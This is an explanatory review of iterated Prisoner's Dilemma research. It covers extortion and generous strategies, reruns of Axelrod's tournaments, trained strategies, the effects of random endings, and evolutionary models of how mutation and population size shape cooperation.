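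Stewart and Plotkin's simulated populations of 100 players started with extortionate strategies and evolved towards generous ones when only zero-determinant strategies were available. When any memory-one strategy could appear, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. WSLS was not robust, but selection still strongly favoured strategies close to it. These results depend on population size, and extortion can do better in very small populations.

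People sometimes resist extortion, unlike Press and Dyson's simulated opponents, which gave in. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but the generous programs earned more overall.

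Extortion was more profitable than generosity in a later experiment, in which people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that some participants still did not become more cooperative. They may not have realised that cooperating would earn them more, or they may have refused to cooperate. Together, the two experiments suggest that extortion is profitable only when opponents have time to learn and do not expect resistance to change anything.

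### Using a longer memory to repair mistakes

With Axelrod's payoffs and a random ending, WSLS returns to cooperation too quickly to keep ALLD out. One remedy is to cooperate only half the time after mutual defection. This lowers ALLD's expected score at w = 0.9 from 31.05 points to 25.2. But two such players take about five rounds longer on average to recover from a slip than two ordinary WSLS players, because both have to cooperate in the same round.

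A player who remembers more than one round can wait without relying on chance. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, proposed a strategy called CORE that counts how often the players' moves match:

1. The count starts at zero. It rises by one after each round in which both players make the same move, up to a fixed threshold.
2. CORE cooperates when the count is at the threshold and defects otherwise.
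3. If the moves differ while the count is at the threshold, it returns to zero. If they differ below the threshold, the count falls by one, but never below zero.

With a threshold of 1, CORE is WSLS with an opening defection. With a threshold of 2, two CORE players defect twice and then cooperate. After a mistake, both defect for two rounds before cooperating again.

Zhang and colleagues showed that in the donation game with infinitely many rounds, CORE is an equilibrium if its threshold is at least c/(b − c). Against CORE, ALLD receives the benefit b in one round and then nothing for as many rounds as the threshold. Its average payoff of b/(threshold + 1) must not exceed the b − c that cooperators earn. If b is only 1.5 times c, WSLS is not an equilibrium, but CORE with a threshold of 2 is.

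The same change works for Axelrod's payoffs with a random ending. A defection against CORE with a threshold of 2 gains 2 points, then costs 2 points in each of the next two rounds if they take place. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$2 \le 2w+2w^2, \quad\text{or}\quad w \ge 0.618.$$

The opening defections make no difference in an infinite match, but they lower the expected score when the match may end soon. At w = 0.9, two CORE players with a threshold of 2 expect 26.2 points each, compared with 30 for two TFT players who make no mistakes. At w = 2/3, they expect 5.7 points instead of 9.

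A higher threshold deters defectors more strongly but increases the payoff lost to each mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared CORE with *all-or-none* strategies, which cooperate only if the players' moves matched in every one of the last k rounds. When k equalled the threshold, CORE players cooperated more often than all-or-none players. A second mismatch during recovery lowers CORE's count by only one, while an all-or-none player starts again. CORE players with different thresholds also cooperated well with each other, whereas all-or-none players with different memory lengths often failed to.

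A strategy called CURE, which defects only when the other player's total defections exceed its own by more than a set number, did slightly better than CORE in a direct contest. But when ALLC was also present, CORE took over, because ALLC can spread by chance among CURE players and CORE exploits ALLC.

*Friendly rivals* are strategies that cooperate with their own kind and never let an opponent finish ahead in the long run. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek searched for them among strategies that remember three rounds. They report that only a tiny fraction of the strategies without randomisation qualify, including CAPRI, which is simple enough to explain in ordinary words. Their result requires endless matches in which later payoffs count as much as earlier ones. With a random ending, any strategy that opens with cooperation can lose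 the first round to a defector and have no chance to catch up.

Strategies that remember two rounds may not need random forgiveness. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* compared strategies whose probabilities of cooperating were all very close to zero or one. In simulations with 1,000 players and frequent mutation, the 65,536 strategies of this kind that remember two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the 16 that remember one round did not. Strategies that remember one round also reached it when their probabilities could take intermediate values, as GTFT's do.

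## Whether tit for tat's success holds in other tournaments

Many strategies can sustain cooperation, and several cope with mistakes better than tit for tat (TFT). TFT owes its reputation as a good all-round choice mainly to its two tournament wins, so it matters whether it would have won other tournaments. Researchers have scored the original matches differently, rerun the surviving programs and run tournaments with hundreds of new strategies. TFT still does well against Axelrod's entrants, but much less well in larger fields or when players make mistakes.

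### Scoring the first tournament differently

Rapoport and colleagues kept the match scores from the first tournament but changed how they chose a winner. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the highest scorer in each group went on to a three-way final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 ways of filling the groups.

| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
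|---|---|---|
| TFT | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

The eight nice programs won 99.7 percent of these tournaments, so Axelrod's advice not to defect first still holds in this format. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of its finals.

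Tit for tat (TFT) lost many of these tournaments by tiny margins. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Stein and Rapoport's both defect in the last two rounds, which earns them 600 points against TFT's 595. In one of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Rapoport's program scored 1,796 points, while TFT and Nydegger's program each scored 1,795. The two programs that defect at the end won most often, and both relied on knowing that a match would last exactly 200 rounds. With a random ending, they could not have timed their defections, and a final between three nice programs would have been a tie.

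Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. TFT came last, because it can never outscore an opponent, and Joss's program, which was twelfth on points, came first. This ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 entries, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that outscored more opponents tended to score fewer points overall.

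Natural selection favors players who earn more points, whereas many sports rank players by matches won. At w = 0.9, ALLD beats every TFT player it meets by 14 points to 9, but TFT players each earn 30 points when they meet each other, so they leave more offspring. Beating a partner is enough to reproduce more only in a tiny population. With just two TFT players and one ALLD player, all playing each other, the TFT players average 19.5 points per match and ALLD averages 14.

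Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, tested 164 strategies in pairs to see how often one could take over a population from the other. The best invaders were strategies trained by computer to maximise total payoff. The group format is also a poor model of selection, because a one-point lead in a final counts as much as a lead of a hundred, whereas in the replicator equation a lead of one point in 1,796 would barely affect growth.

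A more basic problem with the first tournament is that its code is lost. Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019) rebuilt the programs from Axelrod's descriptions and repeated the tournament 500 times. Grofman's program won and TFT came eighth. The original eight nice programs still took the top eight places, with similar scores. When the post applied the replicator equation to these scores, all eight survived and cooperation rose towards 100 percent.

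Some of Axelrod's descriptions are vague, including his description of Graaskamp's program, a kingmaker against which TFT had done unusually well. The rebuilt version may play differently from the original. The success of nice programs in the first tournament is therefore much better established than TFT's rank among them.

### Changing the payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues suspected that TFT might not win if the temptation and the sucker's payoff were far more extreme than in Axelrod's tournaments, such as T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200. They did not run this tournament, but they may be right, because a program that cooperates with TFT for 198 rounds and then defects twice would beat it by 397 points to −3 in a single match. A random ending would prevent a program from timing its defection this precisely, but TFT would then be collectively stable only if matches lasted about 100 rounds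 or more on average.

Kretz (2011), in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did vary the payoffs. He also included every strategy of a given type instead of choosing the entrants. His simplest field has eight strategies, each with a fixed opening move and a fixed reply to each of the opponent's two possible last moves. It includes TFT, ALLC and ALLD, as well as stranger rules such as always doing the opposite of the opponent's last move. Every strategy played all the others and itself, and Kretz eliminated those with below-average scores. He then added up the survivors' scores against each other and repeated the process.

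Tit for tat won this elimination tournament with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but always defect (ALLD) won with Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0. Across 17 sets of payoffs, tit for tat won the eight in which a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector (T − R ≤ P − S).

With Axelrod's payoffs and matches of 1,000 rounds, TFT scores 17,999 points in the first stage, one point below the average, and is eliminated. It would have won if it had survived that stage. ALLD's win is therefore weak evidence that defection is better with these payoffs, but it shows how easily a small change in the rules can change the winner. If matches between copies of the same strategy are left out, ALLD wins with both sets of payoffs, because TFT no longer benefits from cooperating with itself.

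### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the second tournament's entries survives, and Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times with the original five match lengths. The results vary because some programs make random choices. TFT won 63 percent of the runs, Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31 percent, and seven other programs won the rest. TFT also had the highest average score, 2.88 points a round, compared with 2.86 for Borufsen's program. TFT was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's single run, but it could have lost.

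Borufsen's program plays much like TFT but has ways to escape from mutual defection and from alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated. If the opponent seems to be playing at random or defects very often, the program switches to defecting.

The surviving code for Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, contains a bug. It counts the opponent's cooperative moves but does not reset the count when a new match begins, so it could treat a hostile opponent as a cooperative one. With the bug fixed, the program came 12th. Knight and colleagues could not tell whether the bug had affected the 1980 results, because Axelrod may have run each match separately.

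They then asked what would have happened if a few more people had entered. They took the new entrants from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies that Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. The library contained 209 strategies that were not in the original tournament, and they tried adding every possible group of one to four.

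| New strategies added | TFT won | Borufsen's program won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 63 percent above, because each score here is an average over 250 repetitions. Averaging removes most of the luck, so the winner depends mainly on which strategies join. When one newcomer joins, TFT loses first place about 15 percent of the time, usually because the newcomer helps Borufsen's program. Newcomers hardly ever win, even when four join. Knight and colleagues do not explain why TFT does better with four newcomers than with three.

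Tit for tat also did well when the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament were added. It came fourth, behind a generous zero-determinant strategy, Borufsen's program and generous tit for tat.

Mistakes made a bigger difference. When each move in the second tournament had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and the rankings changed substantially. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TFT. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is somewhat unfair to the entrants, many of whom would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned mistakes.

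Finally, they combined the original entries with the whole library, for a total of 272 strategies. Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, finishing 16th. Some of the originals did better when mistakes were added, and the best came fifth at a 1 percent error rate and third at 5 percent. Features that had helped little in Axelrod's cooperative, error-free tournament became useful against more varied opponents.

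Which reciprocal strategy comes first depends largely on the other entrants. Most entrants in Axelrod's second round were willing to cooperate with tit for tat. When more opponents are hostile or easy to exploit, a strategy gains more from telling them apart.

### How trained strategies came to lead

Eleven of the top 15 strategies in the field of 272 were products of computer training. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had created them by playing candidate strategies against the library and keeping those that scored best. For most types of strategy, the training worked as follows:

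1. Create 40 versions of the strategy.
2. Play each version repeatedly against the training opponents and rank the versions by average score.
3. Keep the best ten and replace the others with new versions, made by altering and combining existing ones.
4. Repeat this for 500 generations.

The most successful strategy was a table that lists a move for each of the 64 (2⁶) combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the strategy's own last two moves. The opponent's first two moves can help the strategy distinguish between types of opponent for the rest of the match, while tit for tat ignores everything before the previous round.

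Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Each match lasted 200 rounds, but the strategies were not given this number. The 11 strategies with the highest median scores were all trained, and the best averaged 2.96 points a round. TFT won none of the runs. ALLD beat about 162 of its 175 opponents, but none of the 15 strategies that won the most matches was among the 15 that scored the most points.

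The trained strategies had an important advantage because they had already faced many of their tournament opponents in training. Their success is better evidence of how well a strategy can do against opponents it has adapted to than of how it would do against unfamiliar ones. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports a similar result, in which a trained strategy with a memory of two rounds outscores nearly all the others in the study.

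Harper and colleagues trained strategies only for a high average score, yet the three best never defected first. They cooperated with other strong players but quickly retaliated against weaker ones. Training did not lead to constant defection or extortion. These results support Axelrod's advice to be nice and retaliatory, but count against his advice to keep a strategy simple.

When 5 percent of moves went wrong, a strategy called DBS won about 75 percent of the time. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed it to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. Two strategies trained with mistakes usually took the next two places. They also did well without mistakes, but several strategies trained only on error-free play dropped several places when mistakes were added.

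### What a random ending changes

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments to avoid relying on any one set of strategies. Each tournament had between 3 and 195 strategies chosen at random from the library. There were equal numbers of four types of tournament, which had a fixed length, a random ending, mistakes, or both mistakes and a random ending. The main analysis leaves out tournaments in which the chance of a mistake, or of the match ending, exceeded 10 percent per round.

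The table shows how different kinds of cooperation correlated with a strategy's finishing position. A negative number means strategies that cooperated more in that situation tended to finish nearer the top.

| How often a strategy cooperated | Fixed length | Random ending | Mistakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mutual cooperation | −0.50 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| After the opponent exploited it | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
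| Overall | −0.32 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Cooperative strategies tended to do well in fixed-length matches, but under a random ending, how much a strategy cooperated overall hardly mattered. Forgiving an opponent who had just exploited them was also more strongly linked to a low finish. The figures for both conditions together are less certain because they come from only 117 tournaments.

The random endings also made matches shorter, since a 5 percent chance of ending after each round gives an average of 20 rounds, compared with about 100 in the fixed-length matches. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of an unknown last round from the effect of fewer rounds. Knowing the length gave some strategies a limited advantage. Two of the top 15 strategies in fixed-length tournaments used this knowledge to defect in the last two rounds.

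An earlier analysis, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), included matches whose chance of ending ranged from 0 to 1. Defecting strategies took most of the top places under a random ending, and ALLD came second. Defecting strategies became dominant once the chance of ending reached about 10 percent (w = 0.9).

That is consistent with Axelrod's theorem, by which a population of TFT players resists every newcomer at this w. In a mixed tournament, defectors also meet many strategies that fail to punish them, and the tournament ends before those strategies can become rarer, as they did in Axelrod's simulation of later generations. Match length largely determines whether retaliation has time to make defection unprofitable in a single tournament, but it does not determine which strategies would survive over many generations.

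Mistakes change how much a strategy should forgive. When Glynatsi and colleagues took other traits into account, forgiving after being exploited hurt a strategy's performance least in tournaments with mistakes and most in those with a random ending. Winners of tournaments with mistakes often forgave about half the time, while many winners under a random ending never forgave.

Glynatsi and colleagues kept Axelrod's advice to be nice, but only when matches are long or there are no mistakes. They recommended quick retaliation in short matches and more generosity when mistakes occur. They disagreed with his warnings against being clever or envious, because many winners used complex rules and some exploited weak opponents.

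They also recommended designing strategies that adapt to the field, because winners in most types of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant. TFT adapts automatically by copying its opponents, which they suggested could explain its early success. Copying works less well when many opponents are hostile or easy to exploit, since TFT never takes advantage of those that don't retaliate.

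In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between classic strategies and AI language models. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models what it was. When the chance rose from 10 to 75 percent, the cooperation rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85 to 2 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini's rose from 88 to 96 percent. With a 10 percent chance of ending, TFT kept its two places in a population of 24. With a 75 percent chance it died out, though they ran each of these tournaments only once.

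## Whether evolving populations end up cooperating

A tournament compares a fixed set of entrants, but in an evolving population some strategies die out and mutation brings in new ones. Because no strategy is permanently stable, such a population may switch between cooperation and defection many times. The important measure is therefore the share of time it spends cooperating, which ranges from almost none to almost all in published models. These models differ mainly in population size, how new strategies arise, and who meets whom.

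### Three strategies in an infinite population

The simplest model applies the replicator equation to a population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players. If only ALLC and ALLD are present, ALLD always wins. If only TFT and ALLD are present, TFT wins if it starts above its tipping share, and ALLD wins if TFT starts below it. A mixture of TFT and ALLC does not change. When all three are present, TFT gains on ALLC as long as there are any defectors, because defectors can exploit a TFT player only once.

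The population ends up with either defection or cooperation, depending on the starting mixture, as García and Traulsen (2025) explain in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. With Axelrod's payoffs, solving the replicator equation gives an exact dividing line between the two outcomes. If X = 1/(1 − w) is the mean number of rounds, cooperation wins when

$$(2X-4)\,x_{\text{TFT}} > x_{\text{ALLD}} + 2\,x_{\text{ALLC}}.$$

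Unconditional cooperators hinder cooperation twice as much as defectors do, because defectors exploit them and multiply. The table shows how often populations end up cooperating if every starting mixture of strategies is equally likely.

| Mean number of rounds | Starting mixtures that end in cooperation |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 289 | 99.5% |

These figures assume that using TFT doesn't reduce a player's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by even a tiny amount per match, ALLC gains on TFT whenever defectors are rare. Almost every mixture of the three strategies then ends in defection, though it may take several outbreaks of defection to get there. The next table shows how a population with equal starting shares of the three strategies changes when w = 0.9 and the reduction is very small.

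| Stage | ALLC's share of the population |
|---|---|
| First outbreak of defection ends | 16% |
| Second outbreak begins | 76% |
| Second outbreak ends | 4% |
| Third outbreak begins | 93% |

Each outbreak of defectors removes more ALLC (always cooperate) players than the last. Defectors then decline for longer, so ALLC spreads further before defectors recover. By the third outbreak, ALLC players make up more than 8/9 of the population, and ALLD (always defect) takes over.

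But the equation lets defectors recover even after their share of the population falls to roughly one in 10³⁵, as it does between the first two outbreaks when the deduction is 0.1 points per match. In any real population, they would die out and could return only through mutation. How far ALLC spread before they returned would depend on chance, population size and the mutation rate, which the replicator equation leaves out.

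### One reciprocator among defectors

Axelrod relied on clusters of TFT players to explain how TFT could get started among defectors. In a finite population, the descendants of a single TFT player can also, by chance, become common enough for selection to favor TFT.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, worked out when selection favours tit-for-tat (TFT) replacing unconditional defection (ALLD). In their model, one player reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. A neutral mutant in a population of N players has a 1/N probability of taking over. Selection favours TFT replacing ALLD if a single TFT mutant's probability of taking over, ρ, is greater than 1/N.

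If fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitness of TFT and ALLD players when there are i TFT players, then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{f_i}}.$$

The ratio for i = 1 appears in all N − 1 products, the ratio for i = 2 in N − 2 of them, and so on, so the early stages of the invasion count most. If payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, the products can be approximated by sums, and the mutant's payoff advantage at each stage is weighted in proportion to N − i. In a large population, the average mutant share under this weighting is 1/3. Since the payoff advantage is linear in the mutant's share, selection favours TFT if it does better than ALLD when it makes up a third of the population.

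This is the *one-third law*: under weak selection in a large population, selection favours a single TFT mutant taking over if TFT's tipping share is below 1/3. With Axelrod's payoffs, the condition is

$$3X + 2(X-1) > (X+4) + 2X, \quad\text{or}\quad X > 3.$$

That means w must be above 2/3, or a match of fixed length must have more than three rounds. TFT also becomes collectively stable at w = 2/3, but this is a coincidence of Axelrod's payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, TFT is collectively stable once w reaches 1/3, while the one-third law requires w above 0.6.

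Smaller populations need longer matches.

| Population size | Mean number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 3.08 |
| Very large | 3 |

Nowak and colleagues found that populations of intermediate size are best for getting cooperation started. In a tiny population, a TFT player who loses the first round to a defector gives a substantial advantage to one of its few competitors. In a very large one, selection works against TFT until many players use it. At w = 0.9, the threshold is 1/17 of the population, or about 6 players out of 100 but 588 out of 10,000. Chance is unlikely to produce 588 TFT players unless selection is very weak.

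Their result removes the need for clusters, but a favoured mutant still usually fails to take over. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a case in which a single TFT player in a population of 100 takes over from ALLD with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. On average, about 77 such mutants would have to appear for one to succeed.

### Cycles, and where a population spends its time

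Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations with mutation among the three strategies cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. They subtracted a small amount from TFT's payoff, so ALLD was the only strategy that scored strictly higher against itself than any mutant scored against it. Even so, a population could spend almost all its time at TFT.

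This is possible because the time a population spends with a strategy depends on how long it waits for a successful mutant. Suppose mutations are rare, so that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears, and ignore the cost of TFT:

1. In a population of TFT players, an ALLC mutant takes over with probability 1/N.
2. In a population of ALLC players, an ALLD mutant is very likely to take over, so this stage is short.
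3. In a population of ALLD players, a TFT mutant takes over with probability ρ.

The population then spends about Nρ times as long at TFT as at ALLD. For example, if a TFT mutant is three times as likely as a neutral one to take over, the population spends about three times as long at TFT as at ALLD. The one-third law therefore also indicates whether a population spends more time at TFT than at ALLD, provided selection is weak enough for the law to apply but strong enough for ALLD to replace ALLC easily.

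With stronger selection, the balance shifts towards defection as the population grows, because ρ falls much faster than 1/N. If mutations are rare, a very large population can then spend nearly all its time at ALLD.

### Adding a little non-random matching

The three-strategy model leaves out almost every strategy that could arise. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García and colleagues allowed any strategy that a machine with finitely many states could follow. When players met at random, repetition alone did not produce high levels of cooperation. Indirect invasions moved populations back and forth between cooperation and defection, and defection was more common.

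The result changed when players met others using the same strategy slightly more often than chance would predict. If each round was also likely to be followed by another, conditional strategies led to high levels of cooperation.

The payoffs at w = 0.9 suggest why a small amount can be enough, since TFT players need only just over 1/21 of their matches with each other to spread among defectors. Non-random matching also makes it harder for defectors to return, but this effect is weaker. Suppose ALLC has drifted up to a share x of a TFT population, and a rare defector has a share p of its matches with other defectors. The defector expects

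$$10p + (1-p)(14+36x)$$

points, while the residents earn 30. The share of ALLC at which defectors can invade rises from 44 percent with random matching to 51 percent when p is 10 percent and 58 percent when p is 20 percent. A little non-random matching therefore makes it much easier to leave defection but only slightly harder to leave cooperation. If half of all matches are with a player's own kind, ALLD cannot invade even a population of ALLC players, and cooperation no longer needs repetition at all.

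Neighbourhoods are another way for cooperators to meet each other. In models where players occupy a grid and play their neighbours, adding TFT to ALLC and ALLD supported cooperation across the whole range of payoffs, according to Szabó and Fáth. Patrick Grim's grid models ended with a version of generous tit for tat (GTFT) that forgave about twice as often as the best version under random mixing. But results can depend on small details, such as when players update their strategies. In grid models with only ALLC and ALLD, cooperation survives greater temptations if all players update at once than if they update one at a time.

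### How mutation can protect cooperation

Many studies assume that mutations are extremely rare, because this makes the calculations much faster. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that this assumption can hide most of the cooperation. They simulated populations of 100 or 200 players in an endless donation game. Each strategy set the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it defected. At each update, a player either adopted a random new strategy or compared scores with another player and tended to copy that player's strategy if it had scored higher.

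When mutations were rare, there was little cooperation if the cost of cooperating was more than half the benefit. With 100 players and mutation rates of 1 to 3 percent, cooperation was common even at higher costs. For memory-one strategies, cooperation was most common at mutation rates of 3 to 5 percent.

More mutation does not always increase cooperation. When every update is random, half of all moves are cooperative. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because the population still contains many players whom defectors can exploit. It then rises sharply at around 10 percent, stays high over a range of lower rates, and collapses again when mutations become too rare.

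To explain this pattern, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and a version of GTFT. The results below are for 100 players, a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.7, and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten.

| Mutation rate | Typical population | Moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About a third of each strategy | 57% |
| 2.5% to 6% | Mostly GTFT | About 90% |
| 0.4% or less | Almost always ALLD | Almost none |

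Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. In a population of defectors, GTFT needs to reach about 26 percent before it does better than ALLD, and a steady supply of GTFT mutants makes reaching that share more likely. In a cooperative population, mutation keeps producing a few defectors. An ALLC player loses 0.7 points a round to a defector, while a GTFT player loses only 0.07, so selection keeps ALLC's share low. Without those defectors, ALLC would spread by chance, and once it exceeded 22 percent, ALLD could invade.

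Tkadlec and colleagues also replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, even though two of the three strategies were defectors. This is strong evidence that, in their model, rare mutation harms cooperation by letting ALLC spread unchecked.

A later simulation, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, found no such benefit. In populations of 100, the cooperation rate fell slightly as mutation increased, from 0.825 with no mutation to 0.756 at a rate of 30 percent. But without mutation, unlike with rare mutation, no ALLC or ALLD players can appear once everyone uses the same cooperative strategy, so cooperation cannot break down. The simulation also started from conditions in which cooperation already did well, which left less room for mutation to help.

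### Much larger populations

The most optimistic results come from *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, in which Martin Nowak simulated populations of up to 100,000 players. This was feasible because each player chose only one partner per generation instead of playing everyone. Mutants could have any memory-one or memory-two strategy, but each of their cooperation probabilities had a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and the same chance of being almost 1. That makes extreme strategies such as TFT much more common than they would be if every value were equally likely.

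With 1,000 or more players and a mutation rate around 1 percent, populations reached nearly full cooperation in donation games where the cost was 95 or 99 percent of the benefit. Cooperation stayed high up to a cost of 99.7 percent and collapsed at 99.8 percent. Populations of 100 often failed to reach high levels of cooperation. At a cost of about 95 percent, players with memory-two strategies reached 54 percent of the maximum payoff in a population of 100, 97 percent in a population of 1,000 and 99 percent in a population of 10,000.

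High costs make cooperation fragile because cooperators gain little from each other. In an endless game, defectors can start to spread among TFT players once ALLC's share of the population exceeds 1 − c/b. When the cost is 95 percent of the benefit, that threshold is 5 percent, or 5 players in a population of 100. Chance can easily produce 5 ALLC players, but it is much less likely to produce 500 in a population of 10,000 if selection disfavors them.

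Nowak also measured how long cooperation and defection lasted at this cost. With rare mutations, spells of defection lasted about 270,000 generations on average in populations of 100 and 80,000 in populations of 1,000. With a mutation rate of about 0.5 percent, they lasted only a few hundred generations, because new reciprocators appeared much more often.

Mutation shortened spells of cooperation in populations of 100. In populations of 1,000, a mutation rate of about 0.03 percent extended them to some 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times their length when mutations were very rare. The greater variety of strategies in the larger populations slowed the drift towards ALLC.

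This partly conflicts with the explanation by Tkadlec and colleagues, who found that mutation also stabilised cooperation in populations of 100. The models differ in their costs, their mutants and how they measure payoffs, so whether diversity protects cooperation in small populations may depend on such details. In both models, mutation helps populations escape from defection.

Selection can also be too strong for cooperation to evolve easily. If players almost always copy anyone who scores higher, a few reciprocators among defectors have little chance of surviving their early losses. With the strongest selection tested, populations of 100 spent at most about 15 percent of their time cooperating. Populations of 1,000 could still reach nearly full cooperation, but only within a narrow range of high mutation rates.

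### Which new strategies can arise

Small populations, rare mutations, very strong selection and random matching generally make cooperation less common in these models. The results also depend on which strategies a model includes. García and Traulsen point out that two of the three strategies in the simplest model are cooperative, which biases the model toward cooperation. When they included all eight fixed rules that depend only on the other player's last move, cooperation was somewhat lower.

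How strategies mutate can make a larger difference. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) compared a model in which any of the eight strategies could mutate into any other with one in which each mutation changed only the opening move or one of the two replies. These smaller mutations sharply reduced the range of conditions in which TFT was the most common strategy.

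TFT and ALLC differ only in their reply to defection, so TFT can still turn into ALLC in a single mutation. But ALLD differs from TFT in its opening move and its reply to cooperation, so it needs two mutations to become TFT. One route goes through suspicious tit for tat, which has to spread by chance. This makes it harder for cooperation to start, but doesn't protect it from being lost any more than before.

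The first reciprocators may be even less likely to arise in animals, whose behaviour depends on many connected parts. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots never evolved reciprocity on their own. But when the researchers added an average of one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and the robots helped each other at relatively high rates.

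Nowak's 2026 model assumes instead that a single mutation can produce any strategy and often produces an extreme one. Without this bias towards extreme strategies, his populations failed to reach the maximum payoff in many games. His assumption is more plausible for people, who can invent or learn a whole new strategy at once, than for genetic mutations that make small changes to behaviour.

### Why endless games favour cooperation

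Most of the simulations with frequent mutation assume endless games. Nowak also tested memory-one strategies with a random ending and found essentially the same results, but he used a stopping probability of 0.001, which gives a mean of 1,000 rounds. This shows that the results do not require an endless game, but not whether they hold in short games.

In an endless game, losing the first round to each defector does not lower TFT's average payoff, so TFT has no tipping share to overcome if players make no mistakes. With a random ending, TFT's share in a donation game must exceed

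$$\frac{c}{(b-c)(X-1)}.$$

The table gives this tipping share for a benefit of 1.

| Cost | Mean of 10 rounds | Mean of 100 rounds | Mean of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | no share is enough | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.997 | no share is enough | no share is enough | 33% |

The results at the most extreme costs cannot hold for short matches. At w = 0.9, where matches average ten rounds, no strategy can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if the cost is more than 90 percent of the benefit, however large the population is. Even at a cost of 0.5, match length greatly affects how cooperation begins. In a population of 1,000, about one TFT player is enough to reach the tipping share when matches average 1,000 rounds, but it takes 112 to pass it when they average ten.

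## Whether people and animals cooperate more when the future is longer

In the models, long relationships make cooperation easier to start and harder to displace. In most laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when another round is more likely. But people need practice before the continuation probability (w) affects them much, and many still defect when cooperation is an equilibrium, because they can't be sure what their partner will do. The evidence from animals is thinner, and biologists disagree about how much of it shows reciprocity.

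### Creating a random ending in the laboratory

No laboratory can run an endless game, so experimenters usually end each match at random. After every round, a computer draws a number or someone rolls a die in front of the participants, who know the probability of another round. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. In most later experiments, people play many matches against changing partners and earn money in proportion to their points.

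The payment rule has to make each round count w times as much as the round before it. Paying for every round does this, and so does paying only for the last round, because each round is w times as likely to be the last as the one before it. Paying for one randomly chosen round gives the early rounds too much weight. At w = 0.75, round 2 would count 46 percent as much as round 1, instead of 75 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) advise against this rule in their survey of the experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

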